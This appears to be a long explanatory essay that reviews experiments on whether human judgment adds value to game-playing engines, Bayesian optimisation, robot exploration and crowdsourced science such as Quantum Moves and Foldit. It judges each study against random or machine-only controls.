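The oracle had information that no player has. Whenever the team members disagreed, it played the game out from each of the two moves, using an exact copy of the opponent for the replies and the stronger team member for the team's later moves. It then picked the move that led to the better result. The oracle could pick a move because it was good, or because this particular opponent happened to make a mistake later in the game.

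A simple model shows how much this kind of foresight can achieve by itself. Suppose that Maia's and Leela's moves are always equally good, and that each way of continuing the game has an independent 40% chance of winning. At the first disagreement the oracle can choose between two continuations, so it finds a win 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If both lose, the next disagreement gives it one new continuation to try, which raises the figure to 78%. That is close to the oracle's actual score, even though neither partner in the model is better in any position, so a random choice among reasonable moves would do as well as a human-like partner.

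Real continuations are not independent, and real teams disagree more than twice a game, so we can't use the model to estimate how much of the 0.799 came from foresight. An oracle choosing between Leela's first and second choices would have given a useful comparison. The 0.799 score shows that better combinations of the two players' moves existed against this opponent, but the trained selector's 0.5435 is better evidence of how many a selector could recognise in advance.

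### Variety without people

Programmers can also train a single program to play in different ways. Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of ten AlphaZero players inside one neural network, which receives a label identifying the player along with each position. One player is rewarded only for winning. The other nine also get a reward for placing their pieces differently, on average, from their most similar teammate. This extra reward falls to zero once they are different enough, leaving only the reward for winning.

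The players developed different styles. One tended to put a bishop on the long diagonal, and another castled later than the rest. In 3,233 opening positions, the ten players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when they searched as much as they had in training, and 1.65 when they searched 250 times as much. Much of their variety therefore disappeared with more search, presumably because more of them rated the same move best.

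The team trained on the same total number of games as a single ordinary AlphaZero, yet its best player was 30 rating points stronger than AlphaZero. With a selector choosing which player to follow, the team was 50 points stronger, because different players were good at different openings. A 50-point lead means scoring about 57%. Each player runs its own search, so a fair test of the 50-point lead would give AlphaZero as much search as the whole team. The best player's 30-point lead doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that varied training partners can improve a program that later plays alone.

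The selector here compared the players' own estimates of the position, so it needed no oracle or human judge. These estimates are easy to compare because all ten players share a network, but a person and a program have no such common scale.

Some of this benefit came without rewarding programs for being different. Zahavy and colleagues found that several copies of ordinary AlphaZero, trained from different random starts, together solved more chess puzzles than a single copy did. Teams that were deliberately made more varied solved even more.

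An earlier experiment with Go programs points to the same conclusion. Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe tested whether a team of different and mostly weaker programs could beat a team of copies of the strongest one, with the members of each team voting on every move (*Multi-agent Team Formation*). A team of copies played better than a single copy because each copy started from different random numbers, and a team of four to six different programs played better still.

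Majority voting explains why copies are less useful. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of position, with two plausible moves in each. The strongest program finds the right move 95% of the time in the first kind and 30% in the second, an average of 62.5%. Three copies voting independently are right 99% of the time in the first kind but only 22% in the second, where most of the copies usually choose the wrong move. Their average is 60%. Replacing two of the copies with weaker programs that are right 60% of the time in both kinds raises the team's average to 66%, with 82% in the first kind and 50% in the second.

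Marcolino and colleagues proved that a diverse team can win in this way only if at least one member is more likely than the strongest program to find the best move in some position. They also proved that a diverse team should settle ties by following its strongest member. When one person votes with a stronger program, every disagreement is a tie, so under this rule the person's vote never changes the move.

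### Whether people are still needed

In two-player games, these experiments show little benefit to playing strength that only a human could provide. Programs played better with partners that differed by chance, by design or because different programmers had written them. No experiment here directly compared a human-like partner with an equally strong machine partner, so the human-like partner could still have some advantage. But a team that only wants variety can get it easily from machines.

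The same work on AlphaZero contains some of the better evidence for a human contribution. Zahavy and colleagues collected puzzles that people had composed to confuse chess programs, most of which human players can solve. One set, named after the mathematician Roger Penrose, included blocked positions that are draws even though one side has far more pieces. A version of AlphaZero with shortened training solved 4% of that set and 12% of another.

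The researchers then let AlphaZero begin some of its training games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. It then solved 96% of the Penrose set and 76% of the other set. As with the human positions in KataGo's training, people supplied the positions and the program worked out how to play them. Once it had the positions, making its moves more random during training helped further.

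The program's training did not generalize far. It solved 88% of the remaining Penrose set after training on a random part of it, but only 12% when trained on the first Penrose position and tested on the second. Hand-written examples of the ring attack similarly protected KataGo against close variants and little else.

The diverse AlphaZero team solved more of these puzzles than ordinary AlphaZero without training on them, so machine-generated variety overcame some of the blind spots the puzzles revealed. People composed those puzzles, but a program can also find blind spots, as an attacking program did when it discovered the ring attack in Go. To test whether human puzzles are more useful, a researcher could train one AlphaZero from human puzzles and another from the same number of positions in which a second program had exposed AlphaZero's mistakes, then test both on puzzles from neither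 source.

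## People steering optimisation algorithms

AlphaGo Zero could learn from 29 million games against itself, but a laboratory may be able to afford only a few dozen trials. According to *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, a typical search for a better material involves 5 to 15 variables, and each experiment can take days or weeks and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Someone who knows roughly which values to try could save much of that budget.

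### One cycle of Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a common method for such searches. It starts from a few experiments, chosen at random or by an expert, and then repeats three steps:

1. The program fits a model that predicts the result of every possible experiment and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The usual choice, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar experiments give similar results, so its predictions are most certain near past trials.
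2. An "acquisition function" scores each possible experiment, giving credit for uncertainty as well as for a good predicted result, and the laboratory runs the one with the highest score.
3. The program adds the result to its data and fits the model again.

Suppose the best yield so far is 70%. The model predicts 70% for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 60% for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 15. One common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a recipe would beat the record, counting failures as zero. For a prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a record of *m*, it equals

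(μ − *m*)Φ(*z*) + σφ(*z*), where *z* = (μ − *m*)/σ

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard bell curve. The formula gives 0.8 points for A and 2.3 for B, so the program tests B, even though B has only a one in four chance of beating the record. Someone watching might well think this was a mistake.

People can intervene in this cycle in several ways, and their mistakes have different costs.

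| Intervention | What the person does | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Says in advance where good results probably lie | Trials in a poor region until the data outweigh the prior |
| Veto | Rules out an experiment or a region | The best result, if it lies there |
| Suggested point | Names an experiment to run | One trial |
| Pairwise preference | Says which of two candidates is better | A distorted model, which affects many later trials |
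| Choice among alternatives | Picks from the program's short list | Usually small, since the program has already screened the list |

A veto can be permanent. The same tutorial describes AntBO, an antibody-design program that searches only among sequences similar to antibodies known to be practical, because many high-scoring sequences would be impossible to make. People who have no way to veto a candidate may improvise one. When Savage and del Rio Chanona had students choose from short lists, one student used up a trial on a candidate that looked bad so that the program would stop recommending it.

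### Engineers against algorithms

The most detailed comparison of people and Bayesian optimisation comes from Lam Research, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) simulated plasma etching, in which reactive gas cuts a deep, narrow hole into a film on a silicon wafer. Players chose recipes of 11 settings, such as pressure, power and gas flows, and received six measurements and an image of the hole for each recipe. They aimed to bring all six measurements within the target range as cheaply as possible. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch of recipes added another $1,000.

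Three senior and three junior process engineers played. They made rapid progress at first, then slowed when they had to satisfy all six requirements at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000.

The researchers then ran three versions of Bayesian optimisation 100 times each, starting from 32 random recipes. Only 13 of the 300 attempts reached the target for less than the expert's $105,000. The researchers stopped most of the failed attempts at that cost but let one continue, and it reached the target at $739,000.

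Next, the algorithms took over from the expert partway through. They received the results of the expert's experiments up to one of five hand-over points, A to E, and a narrower range for the settings that the expert had chosen. The table shows how often each method beat the expert's cost.

| Search method | Full range, no expert | With help from the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Random recipes | Under 0.2% | 13% (narrower range only) |
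| Algorithm with a linear model | Under 1% | 20% (range and data to point A) |
| Algorithm with a tree-structured model | 2% | 43% (range and data to point A) |
| Algorithm with a Gaussian process | 11% | 42% (range and data to point A) |

The first row serves as a random control. Random recipes from the expert's range would have beaten the expert about as often as the best algorithm did when it searched the full range. Much of the expert's contribution was therefore to rule out most of the space. The random success rate for the full range, 0.003%, is a rough estimate because it represents about one success in 35,000 samples.

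Even when they took over at point A, the algorithms were more likely to raise the cost than to lower it. Handing over at point C gave the best results, with a median cost of $52,000 using the Gaussian process, about half what the expert spent alone.

The total cost, meaning the expert's spending before the hand-over plus the algorithm's spending after it, forms a V when plotted against the hand-over point. Handing over later lowers the total cost as long as each extra $1,000 spent on the expert's experiments saves more than $1,000 on the algorithm's. This is true early on because the expert's experiments provide data on which part of a huge space is promising. Once the algorithm has that data, further experiments by the expert cost as much as before but add little.

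The engineers' method also suited the early stage better. In 95% of their recipes they changed only one or two settings at a time, while the algorithms changed many at once. Changing so few makes it easy to see what each setting does, but near the target the settings interact, and a change that corrects one measurement can spoil another.

The figures behind the halved cost are not directly comparable, since $52,000 is the median of 100 runs and $105,000 is the result of one person playing once. That person was also the best of the group, and may have been lucky. If so, the benchmark was too hard for the algorithms, but that luck also helped the combined runs, which all used the same expert's data. Kanarik and colleagues repeated the test with data from other players and found the V-shaped pattern again, although the savings varied with the person and the algorithm.

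The scoring also favoured the engineers. They submitted about four recipes per batch, at $1,250 each, while the algorithms submitted one at a time, at $2,000 each. The algorithms did not use the images and started with no knowledge of plasma physics. The experiment is therefore good evidence that knowledge of the process saves money, but weaker evidence that a person has to supply it. Kanarik and colleagues suggest that a program could compete with their strategy by starting from data on similar processes or from a well-chosen prior.

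### Real and simulated advisers

The expert in the etching game had to work out where the target was, whereas the people in some other studies of human steering had already seen the answer.

In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020) asked 21 people to help an algorithm find the highest point of a curve. The algorithm picked a position along the curve and the person reported its height. Participants could see both the true curve and the algorithm's current model of it, and they were allowed to give false answers. For example, if the algorithm was about to settle on a minor peak, a participant could draw it towards the highest peak by exaggerating a height on that side.

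With this help, the algorithm found higher points, and found them faster, than with true answers. Moderate exaggeration seemed to work best. The two participants who did worse than the standard algorithm had either misunderstood the task or given some random answers. People were much less able to steer the algorithm in a small pilot that did not show them its model.

Since the participants knew where the peak was, they could have ended the search at once by pointing to it. The experiment shows that people can learn how an algorithm responds and use this to pass on what they know to it. It doesn't test whether an expert's hunches about an unknown problem are any good.

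Huang, Filstroff and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge*, asked people for comparisons, which are usually easier to give than numbers. Before the search began, an adviser looked at a series of paired points and said which of each pair had the higher value. The program used the answers to estimate the rough shape of the function, then refined that estimate with real trials. The answers and the trials had equal weight at first, but by the fiftieth trial the answers' weight had fallen to about 7%.

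Most of the advisers were simulated, so the researchers could set their accuracy. Advisers who were right half the time, no better than chance, made the search worse than standard Bayesian optimisation. When advisers were right at least 60% of the time, the final result was at least as good as the standard method's, and most of the benefit came early in the search.

Eight students also took part. They studied a plot of each function for two minutes and then answered 25 questions from memory. Their average accuracy was between 70% and 77%, depending on the function, and their answers clearly sped up the search. Their knowledge was imperfect, but they had seen each function, unlike a chemist working with a new reaction.

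Uninformed advice did harm here, but random choices from a short list often did none in Savage and del Rio Chanona's simulations. This is probably because a random choice affects only which experiment comes next, and the program still learns from a true result. A wrong comparison becomes part of the program's estimate of the function and can skew its choices for many trials.

Advice also takes time, so an automated laboratory would lose much of its speed if it waited for a person before every experiment. Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024), in *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?*, let the search run without waiting and added advice whenever it arrived. When the search used a Gaussian process as its model, the advice significantly improved results on all four test functions, even if each round had only a 10% chance of bringing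 three new comparisons. When the model was a neural network, the advice made results worse on one of the functions, possibly because the weight of the advice never fell.

All the advisers in this study were simulated. On the test functions, they reported which of two points was closer to the best solution. Few real experts could do that for a function of ten variables. On drug-discovery data, the researchers also tried a more realistic adviser, a model trained on the preferences of 35 chemists, and concluded that occasional advice was useful there too.

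Savage and del Rio Chanona's six participants, all chemical engineering postgraduates, had to rely on general knowledge. They worked on two simulated problems, designing a coiled reactor and scheduling light and nutrients for pigment-producing bacteria. They could propose up to eight starting experiments, then chose from the program's short lists for 32 rounds. On average they beat standard Bayesian optimisation on both problems.

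Much of the gain on the bacteria problem came from the starting experiments. The students mostly proposed simple schedules that stayed constant or steadily rose or fell, and these worked better than random ones. A programmer could build such schedules into the algorithm's starting set, so that nobody would have to take part in the 32 rounds. No real or simulated chooser picked at random on these two problems, so we can't tell how much the students' judgment added in the later choices.

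### When people explore less

People who search without an optimiser may examine many options without covering much of the space. In *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022) asked 40 novice designers to improve the speed and accuracy of a technique for touching distant objects in virtual reality. The technique had four settings. Half the designers adjusted the settings themselves. The other half tested 40 designs proposed by a Bayesian optimiser, then chose among the best.

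The designers working alone tried 271 designs on average, nearly seven times as many as the optimiser proposed. Yet the optimiser's designs covered about 1.5 times as much of the design space, measured as the number of equal-sized regions containing at least one design. Some designers said they had spent most of their time fine-tuning, or that starting again would have taken too long.

The optimiser's wider coverage is less impressive than it sounds. Splitting each setting's range in half gives 16 regions, and 40 random designs would cover about 15 of them on average. The optimiser also chose its first ten designs at random.

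The group with the optimiser produced more accurate designs, overshooting the target by 1.5 cm on average, compared with 2.2 cm for the other group. There was no significant difference in speed. But the optimiser group fully measured 40 designs each, while the other group measured about 12 and tried the rest informally. The extra measurement may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

Nobody in this experiment steered the optimiser, so it doesn't show whether steering would have narrowed the search. The designers' comments suggest it might have. Several were confused when a new proposal was worse than the last, and one wanted to skip designs that he "knew wouldn't work". With a veto, they might have blocked the uncertain trials that Bayesian optimisation uses to explore. Kanarik and colleagues similarly warn that engineers will have to resist intervening when an algorithm tries recipes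 that look wasteful.

Narrowing a search can improve it. The etching expert made success far more likely by ruling out most of the space, whereas the novice designers kept to a small part of it without knowing whether it was the right part.

People may also veto an option for good reasons that the score leaves out. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) lists safety, regulation and the difficulty of scaling up a process among the concerns that are hard to write into a program. A veto on those grounds might lower the best score found and still improve the result.

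### Limiting the damage from bad advice

Researchers have found a way to let people guide a robot's exploration without letting their mistakes shape what it learns. If a robot arm has to stack blocks in a certain order, for example, random movements will almost never complete the stack. A robot that just seeks out new situations will waste time on many that are unrelated to stacking.

In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023), people say which of two situations a robot has already reached is closer to the goal. A neural network uses their answers to estimate the distance *d* from each situation to the goal. The robot then returns to a situation it has reached before, picked with a probability proportional to exp(−α*d*), and moves randomly from there. If it is choosing between two situations with estimated distances of 1 and 2, and α is 1, it picks the one with the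 shorter estimate 73% of the time. If people have ranked the two the wrong way round, it still picks the one that is actually closer 27% of the time. If α were zero, people's answers would have no effect on the choice.

The robot learns its skills separately from people's answers. If it tries to reach one situation and ends up in another, it stores its movements as an example of how to reach the second. That example is correct whatever people said about either situation, so wrong answers can send the robot to unhelpful places but can't make its examples wrong. More commonly, a program learns a reward from people's judgments and tries to maximise it, and errors in the reward can leave it stuck on the wrong behaviour.

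Torne and colleagues compared the method with others on six simulated tasks, using simulated answers. It beat learning a reward from the same kind of answers. It also beat a method that seeks out novelty on the only task where they compared the two, in which the robot had to find its way through four rooms. When they made the answers less reliable, learning took longer but still succeeded.

In another test, 109 volunteers from 13 countries gave 2,678 answers to help train a robot in a simulated kitchen, and most spent only a couple of minutes doing so. The robot learned better from their answers than from simulated ones or from 1,670 answers by four people. But the larger group also gave more answers than the four people did, so we can't tell whether the variety of people helped. The method also worked on a real robot, which started with five demonstrations and then learned to pick up and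 place objects with about 130 answers over 20 hours.

People probably did well here because anyone can see which of two half-finished stacks is closer to completion. Making the same judgment about two etching recipes requires special knowledge.

### A person using a rule from a self-driving laboratory

A self-driving laboratory combines automated experiments with an algorithm that chooses each next experiment. People usually contribute their knowledge to such a system at the start, but in a recent Japanese experiment, a person took over a search using what they had learned from the algorithm's data.

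In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues (2026) used Bayesian optimisation to grow thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor for power electronics. The program adjusted the temperature, the power, and the flows of argon and oxygen to minimise the film's Urbach energy, a measure of disorder. After seven initial runs at different temperatures, the program chose the settings for 59 more. Its best film, from run 56, had an Urbach energy of 182 millielectronvolts, compared with a previous best of 280 for films made by this method.

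The researchers then fitted a second model to the 66 results to find out how each setting affected them. Each setting's effect was largely independent of the others, except that the best oxygen flow depended somewhat on the temperature. This suggested adjusting one setting at a time, then adjusting temperature and oxygen together.

A person followed this rule without any help from an optimiser.

| | Runs | Lowest energy |
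|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 56 | 182 meV |
| Person, one setting at a time | 58 | 183 meV |
| Person, temperature and oxygen together | 65 | 182 meV or lower |
| Person, temperature and oxygen together | 85 | 163 meV |

The person and the algorithm were about level after 65 runs. A repeat of the algorithm's best recipe gave 184 meV, so a difference of 1 or 2 meV means little. The person's later improvement to 163 meV is too large to dismiss as variation between repeats. But the algorithm stopped at 66 runs, while the person continued to 85 and used a rule that had taken 66 runs to discover. A fair test would give the algorithm as many runs as the person and restrict its search to the same narrow range of temperature and oxygen.

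Wakabayashi and colleagues later made 63 more runs, spread widely over the space, and none beat 163 meV. These runs aren't a fair random control, because the researchers placed them as far as possible from the earlier runs, and so away from the best region.

The automated system was much faster, at seven or eight runs a day. By the researchers' estimate, it reached 182 meV in about 8 working days, while a person working without automation would need about 22. Most of the time saved came from the equipment, since the number of runs was similar in both cases.

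In the etching game, changing one or two settings at a time seems to have hindered the engineers near the target, because the settings interacted. The same approach worked well with gallium oxide, and the algorithm's data had indicated in advance that it probably would.

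## Human choices compared with random choices

Most studies of people steering an algorithm did not test whether random steering would have worked as well. Several experiments in chemistry and physics compared human choices with random ones, but their results depend heavily on how the researchers made the random choices.

### Chemists and a robot in Glasgow

In *Human versus Robots in the Discovery and Crystallization of Gigantic Polyoxometalates* (2017), Duros, Grizou and colleagues at the University of Glasgow set out to map the conditions under which a large molybdenum compound forms crystals. A robot mixed solutions in chosen proportions, heated them and left them overnight to crystallise. Every run began with the same 89 earlier results. An algorithm, a chemist or a random draw then chose ten experiments in each of ten rounds. The algorithm and the chemists, who were doctoral students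 from the same laboratory, could use the results so far.

The researchers scored each run by training a separate program on the results and measuring how often the program correctly predicted whether an experiment would give crystals. Each method had two runs.

| Who chose the experiments | Average accuracy after 100 experiments | Experiments that gave crystals |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 82.4% | 27 and 32 |
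| Chemist | 77.1% | 26 and 47 |
| Random draw | 68.7% | 4 and 2 |

The starting accuracy was 68.1%, so the random experiments added almost nothing. The chemist who got 47 crystals had moved outwards from known successes in small steps, which works well for making crystals but is a slow way to find out where they stop forming. The algorithm went directly to where it predicted they would stop.

The chemists clearly beat chance, but this was an easy test. The random draws covered the whole range of mixtures and ignored the 89 earlier results, and very few of those mixtures crystallised. A simple program that drew at random from mixtures close to those already known to crystallise would have been harder to beat.

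Two years later, Duros, Grizou and colleagues combined the chemists with the algorithm in *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition*. In each round the algorithm proposed 20 experiments and a chemist picked ten for the robot to run. Three teams reached an average accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 71.8% for the algorithm alone and 66.3% for chemists alone. The teams also found crystals across a larger volume of the space of mixtures. They pulled ahead of the algorithm in the second half of the experiment and finished with a volume of 2.12, in arbitrary units, compared with 1.56 for the algorithm.

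This study had two of the four arms of a fair comparison, the AI alone and the AI plus a human. It had no arm in which ten of the 20 proposals were picked at random. That arm matters because the teams had both a chemist and a list of proposals twice as long as the algorithm had alone. The longer list may have included experiments that the algorithm would otherwise have left out, so even a random choice from it might have widened the search. The volume measure could exaggerate this effect. In 2017 the researchers calculated volume by fitting the smallest convex shape around all the mixtures that gave crystals. If they did the same here, a single chance success far from the other mixtures could have added a lot to the volume.

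The chemists' choices followed steady preferences. One strongly favoured mixtures with more of the reducing agent, another moved towards more perchloric acid, and the third behaved much like the first. A steady preference can take a search further than ten unconnected picks would, but a program could also choose a direction at random and keep to it.

The robot never ran the ten proposals the chemist rejected in each round. Running them would have shown whether the chemist had chosen the more informative half. The robot could do ten experiments a day, so a full run with random picks would have taken about ten working days.

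The accuracy scores also have a problem. The researchers tested the predictions on 989 experiments, which is exactly the 89 starting results plus 100 from each of the study's nine runs. If that is where the test set came from, the teams had chosen nearly a third of the experiments in it. A program trained on one team's results would then have had an advantage in predicting the results of another team with similar habits. This could also explain why the chemists working alone ended slightly below the starting accuracy of 66.5% on this test, although chemists had gained nine points in 2017.

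The study also had only five runs. All three teams ranked above both runs of the algorithm on a measure of how widely each run explored, but that would happen by chance one time in ten. The study gives some reason to think that a team explores more widely than the algorithm alone, but it doesn't show that the chemists' judgment was the cause.

### Popular ingredients

Jia, Lynch and colleagues at Haverford College in Pennsylvania studied metal oxides that crystallise around an organic molecule called an amine. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019), they found 415 different amines in 5,010 published crystal structures. Seventy of these amines, or 17%, appeared in 79% of the structures.

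Jia and colleagues tested whether chemists favoured those 70 amines because they work better. They ran about ten random reactions with each of 27 popular amines and 28 that were rare or absent in the published record. At least one reaction gave a good crystal for 63% of the popular amines and 75% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students who scored the crystals did not know which amines were popular. Prices didn't explain the preference either. Jia and colleagues concluded that chemists had mostly been following precedent.

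The laboratory's own notebooks showed the same habit. Over three years, three students had run 557 reactions to make vanadium borates, almost all of them at pH 8. The random reactions worked over a wide range of pH, although those at higher pH were more likely to work.

Jia and colleagues then trained one set of programs on 467 of the students' reactions and another on 370 random ones, using the same 37 amines in both. They tested both sets on 110 new reactions with other amines. The best program trained on random reactions was right 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the best one trained on the students' reactions. Only 41 of the new reactions succeeded, so always predicting failure would have scored 63%. The students' three years of work therefore helped little in predicting reactions with new amines. The program trained on their reactions correctly predicted 46% of the successful reactions,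 while the one trained on random reactions correctly predicted 85%.

### Measuring coverage by nearest neighbours

Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to better coverage. To measure coverage, they found the distance from each reaction in a set to its *k*-th nearest neighbour and averaged these distances. A larger average means the reactions are more spread out.

Small values of *k* mostly detect near-duplicates, while larger values measure how widely the whole set is spread. Suppose one chemist runs two experiments each at pH 2, 5 and 8, and another runs six at intervals of 0.1 from pH 7.5 to 8.0. With *k* = 1, the first chemist's average distance to the *k*-th nearest experiment is 0, because every experiment has an exact duplicate, and the second's is 0.1. With *k* = 2, the averages are 3 and about 0.13. The random reactions were more spread out than the students' for all *k* above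 10.

The researchers also measured distances from the training reactions to the test reactions. The random set was closer to the test set for values of *k* up to 60, which should make predictions based on it more reliable. But they had also generated the test reactions at random, so we would expect the random training set to resemble them. The students' data might have performed better on a test of reactions that chemists wanted to run.

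Other details make the ten-point gap less certain. The researchers tried seven versions of the prediction program. The random data gave the better result in four and the students' data in three. The two best programs disagreed on 23 of the 110 test reactions, and the one trained on random data was right on 16 of those. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eleven.

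In a follow-up experiment, the program trained on human choices made fewer and safer suggestions, but it would have missed successes that the program trained on random choices found. Jia and colleagues ran 100 reactions that one program expected to succeed and the other expected to fail. For two amines, both programs had such reactions to propose, and 16 of 20 worked from the program trained on human choices, compared with 12 of 20 from the one trained on random choices. For six other amines, only the program trained on random choices had any to propose. Of those 60 proposals, 26 worked, with at least one success for every amine.

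### People set the limits, chance picks within them

Human judgment also shaped these random reactions. Jia and colleagues limited acidity and the quantity of amine to ranges based on what was physically possible, and made values near the published recipe the most likely. Connor Coley, a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Chemistry World that one could say the team had exchanged one bias for another. Lee Cronin, who led the Glasgow work, doubted that the result would apply to problems such as finding new types of reaction, where the options do not vary continuously.

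Coley's point helps explain why random choices did so badly in Glasgow and so well at Haverford. In Glasgow they ranged over the whole space, and 3% gave crystals. At Haverford they stayed within limits chemists had set, and 37% of the test reactions succeeded. The chemistry was different, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. But in Kanarik and colleagues' etching game, random recipes also did far better within the expert's range than outside it. In all three studies, human knowledge helped rule out hopeless regions. Only the Haverford study tested what people added by choosing individual experiments within a promising region, and their choices did worse than random ones.

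The Haverford students, however, were trying to make crystals, not build a varied dataset, and they changed one thing at a time so that they could interpret the results. The study is good evidence about chemists' habits but weaker evidence about what chemists could do if asked to explore. Schrier and Norquist, who co-wrote the study, write in *Rolling the dice again* that random choice is a better way to collect training data than relying on people, but not the best way.

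### Quantum Moves

The best-known claim that ordinary people can search better than an algorithm came from the video game Quantum Moves, and it turned out to rest on a programming error. Jacob Sherson's group at Aarhus University in Denmark based the game on a problem in quantum computing. A focused laser beam, called an optical tweezer, has to fetch an atom and carry it to a target as fast as possible without disturbing it. The player sees the atom as liquid in a well and has to move it without spilling any. The score, called fidelity, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the atom's final state matches the intended one.

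The group's paper, *Exploring the Quantum Speed Limit with Computer Games* (2015), appeared in *Nature* in April 2016. It reported that players succeeded where numerical optimisation failed. The group's algorithm started from random paths and did worse than the players, even after hundreds of millions of steps. The group got still better results by using the players' solutions as starting points for further optimisation.

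The physicist Dries Sels doubted this, and in *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?* (2017) he showed that one of the simplest methods available easily beat the players. His program split the tweezer's path into 40 time steps and gave each a random position. It then visited the steps in random order, tried all 128 possible positions at each, and kept the best, repeating this until nothing changed. One pass took a few seconds on a laptop, and many random starts needed only about four passes.

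Sels also showed that his algorithm didn't need a clever starting point. He ran it from 100 random starts with the same time limit, and the best result was only 1% better than the worst. Quantum effects hardly matter in this problem, so players could use the same intuition that helps someone carry a full glass of water.

Allan Grønlund, a computer scientist also at Aarhus, repeated the test. In *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves*, Grønlund (2019) found that two other standard methods also beat all the players from random starts, including a basic version of the method that had supposedly failed. He asked the group for its code, which arrived almost half a year later, and found a wrong sign in one formula. The error made the algorithm search for the worst laser beam strength instead of the best, so it gradually turned the tweezer off. *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS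 algorithm implementation* (Grønlund, 2020) reports that the algorithm outperformed every player once the sign was corrected.

Grønlund found other faults in the comparison. The group had refined the players' solutions with a different algorithm from the one it used on random starts, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the starting points. The group had also credited the players with discovering two strategies, but when Grønlund plotted the players' solutions, he saw only one. The algorithm had found the other.

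*Nature* retracted the paper at the authors' request on July 22, 2020, according to Science News' *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task*. Sherson's group explains in ScienceAtHome's *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper* that it had unintentionally compared the players with a severely handicapped algorithm. The corrected algorithm alone did about as well as the players and computer had together.

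The error went uncorrected for almost four years, partly because the algorithm's poor result fitted the story about human intuition. A large human advantage is a reason to check the algorithm's side of the comparison first.

### Different kinds of random start

The group rebuilt its software and tried again with a new game. In *Crowdsourcing human common sense for quantum control*, Jensen, Gajdacz and colleagues (2020) started the same optimiser from either players' paths or random paths on three problems. This is close to an ideal random control, since only the source of the starting point differs.

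On the original problem of fetching an atom, the players' paths were better starting points for the optimiser than random ones. There are two good strategies. The tweezer can start in front of the atom and pull it straight towards the target, or start behind the atom and swing it backwards first, which is faster. The optimiser found both strategies when it started from the players' paths, but only the slower one when it started from more than 20,000 random paths.

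This was mostly because the random paths were too jagged. Each had an independent random position at every time step, whereas a player dragging a cursor naturally produces a smooth path. To lead to the backward swing, a path must keep the tweezer behind the atom for roughly the first 29 steps. A random position falls behind the atom only a quarter of the time, so the chance of 29 in a row is less than one in 10¹⁷.

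Jensen and colleagues therefore tried smoother random paths, in which the tweezer stayed in one random position for a whole block of steps. With four blocks or fewer, about 1% to 3.5% of these paths led to the faster strategy, compared with about 13% of the players' paths. They expected random paths made of a few straight lines to do much better than blocks, but did not test them. Sels's better algorithm did not need human starting points. It found both strategies from jagged random starts because it can move the steps of a path, one at a time, from one side of the atom to the other.

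On the second problem, splitting a cloud of very cold atoms in two, players' paths and random paths led to the same best solutions. The third problem, shaking such a cloud into a higher energy state, was the hardest, and Sels's method failed completely on it. Players' paths led to the best result for some time limits and random paths for others, so the two together did better than either alone. This is the clearest sign in the study that people supplied useful diversity, although combining two different kinds of random path might also have done better than using one.

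The players' paths had a more consistent advantage when the optimiser could use only a few starting points. On all three problems, small samples of players' paths gave better results on average than equally small samples of random paths, and the advantage shrank as the samples grew. Here the players' input mainly saved computing time, as the theory of random restarts would predict when a partner knows roughly where to begin.

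### What Foldit was compared with

Foldit, a game in which players fold proteins on a screen, has a better record. It grew out of a project in which volunteers ran a protein-folding program on their home computers and watched its progress on a screen saver. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker recalls that some volunteers wrote to complain that the computer was folding badly and that they could do better.

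*Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* describes a competition between trained crystallographers, undergraduates, Foldit players and automatic model-building programs to build a model of a protein from X-ray data. A team of Foldit players produced the most accurate structure, once the organisers had left out the parts of the protein with no fixed shape. The players therefore beat a machine-only control, but the contest involved a single protein and no competitor that chose at random. The players also used Foldit's own software, so the result compares people using one set of programs with a different set of programs working alone.

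Players have also designed new proteins. According to the review *Recent advances in de novo protein design*, they produced more than ten million models, and Foldit's developers made and tested 146 of the best, of which 56 folded well. This 38% success rate is impressive for amateurs, but we can't know what people added without knowing how many designs from an automatic method would have folded. The same problem applies to *Drugit*, a version of the game for designing drug molecules. Players suggested several thousand molecules, software and an expert panel narrowed them down, and laboratory tests confirmed that one bound to its target as the player had intended. A large set of random but plausible molecules might also have contained a success after so much filtering.

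Jensen and colleagues point out that only a small share of Foldit players produce scientifically useful results, and only after long training, whereas the average Quantum Moves player's path was a better starting point than a random one. If Foldit depends on rare experts, its developers need a reliable way to recognise good solutions, which the game's scoring provides.

Foldit players can also write programs, called recipes, that carry out parts of their method inside the game. *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* reports that the winning players on four puzzles generally folded the protein by hand at first and ran recipes towards the end. This resembles the etching game, where the expert did best by handing over to the algorithm partway through, except that in Foldit people also wrote the algorithms.

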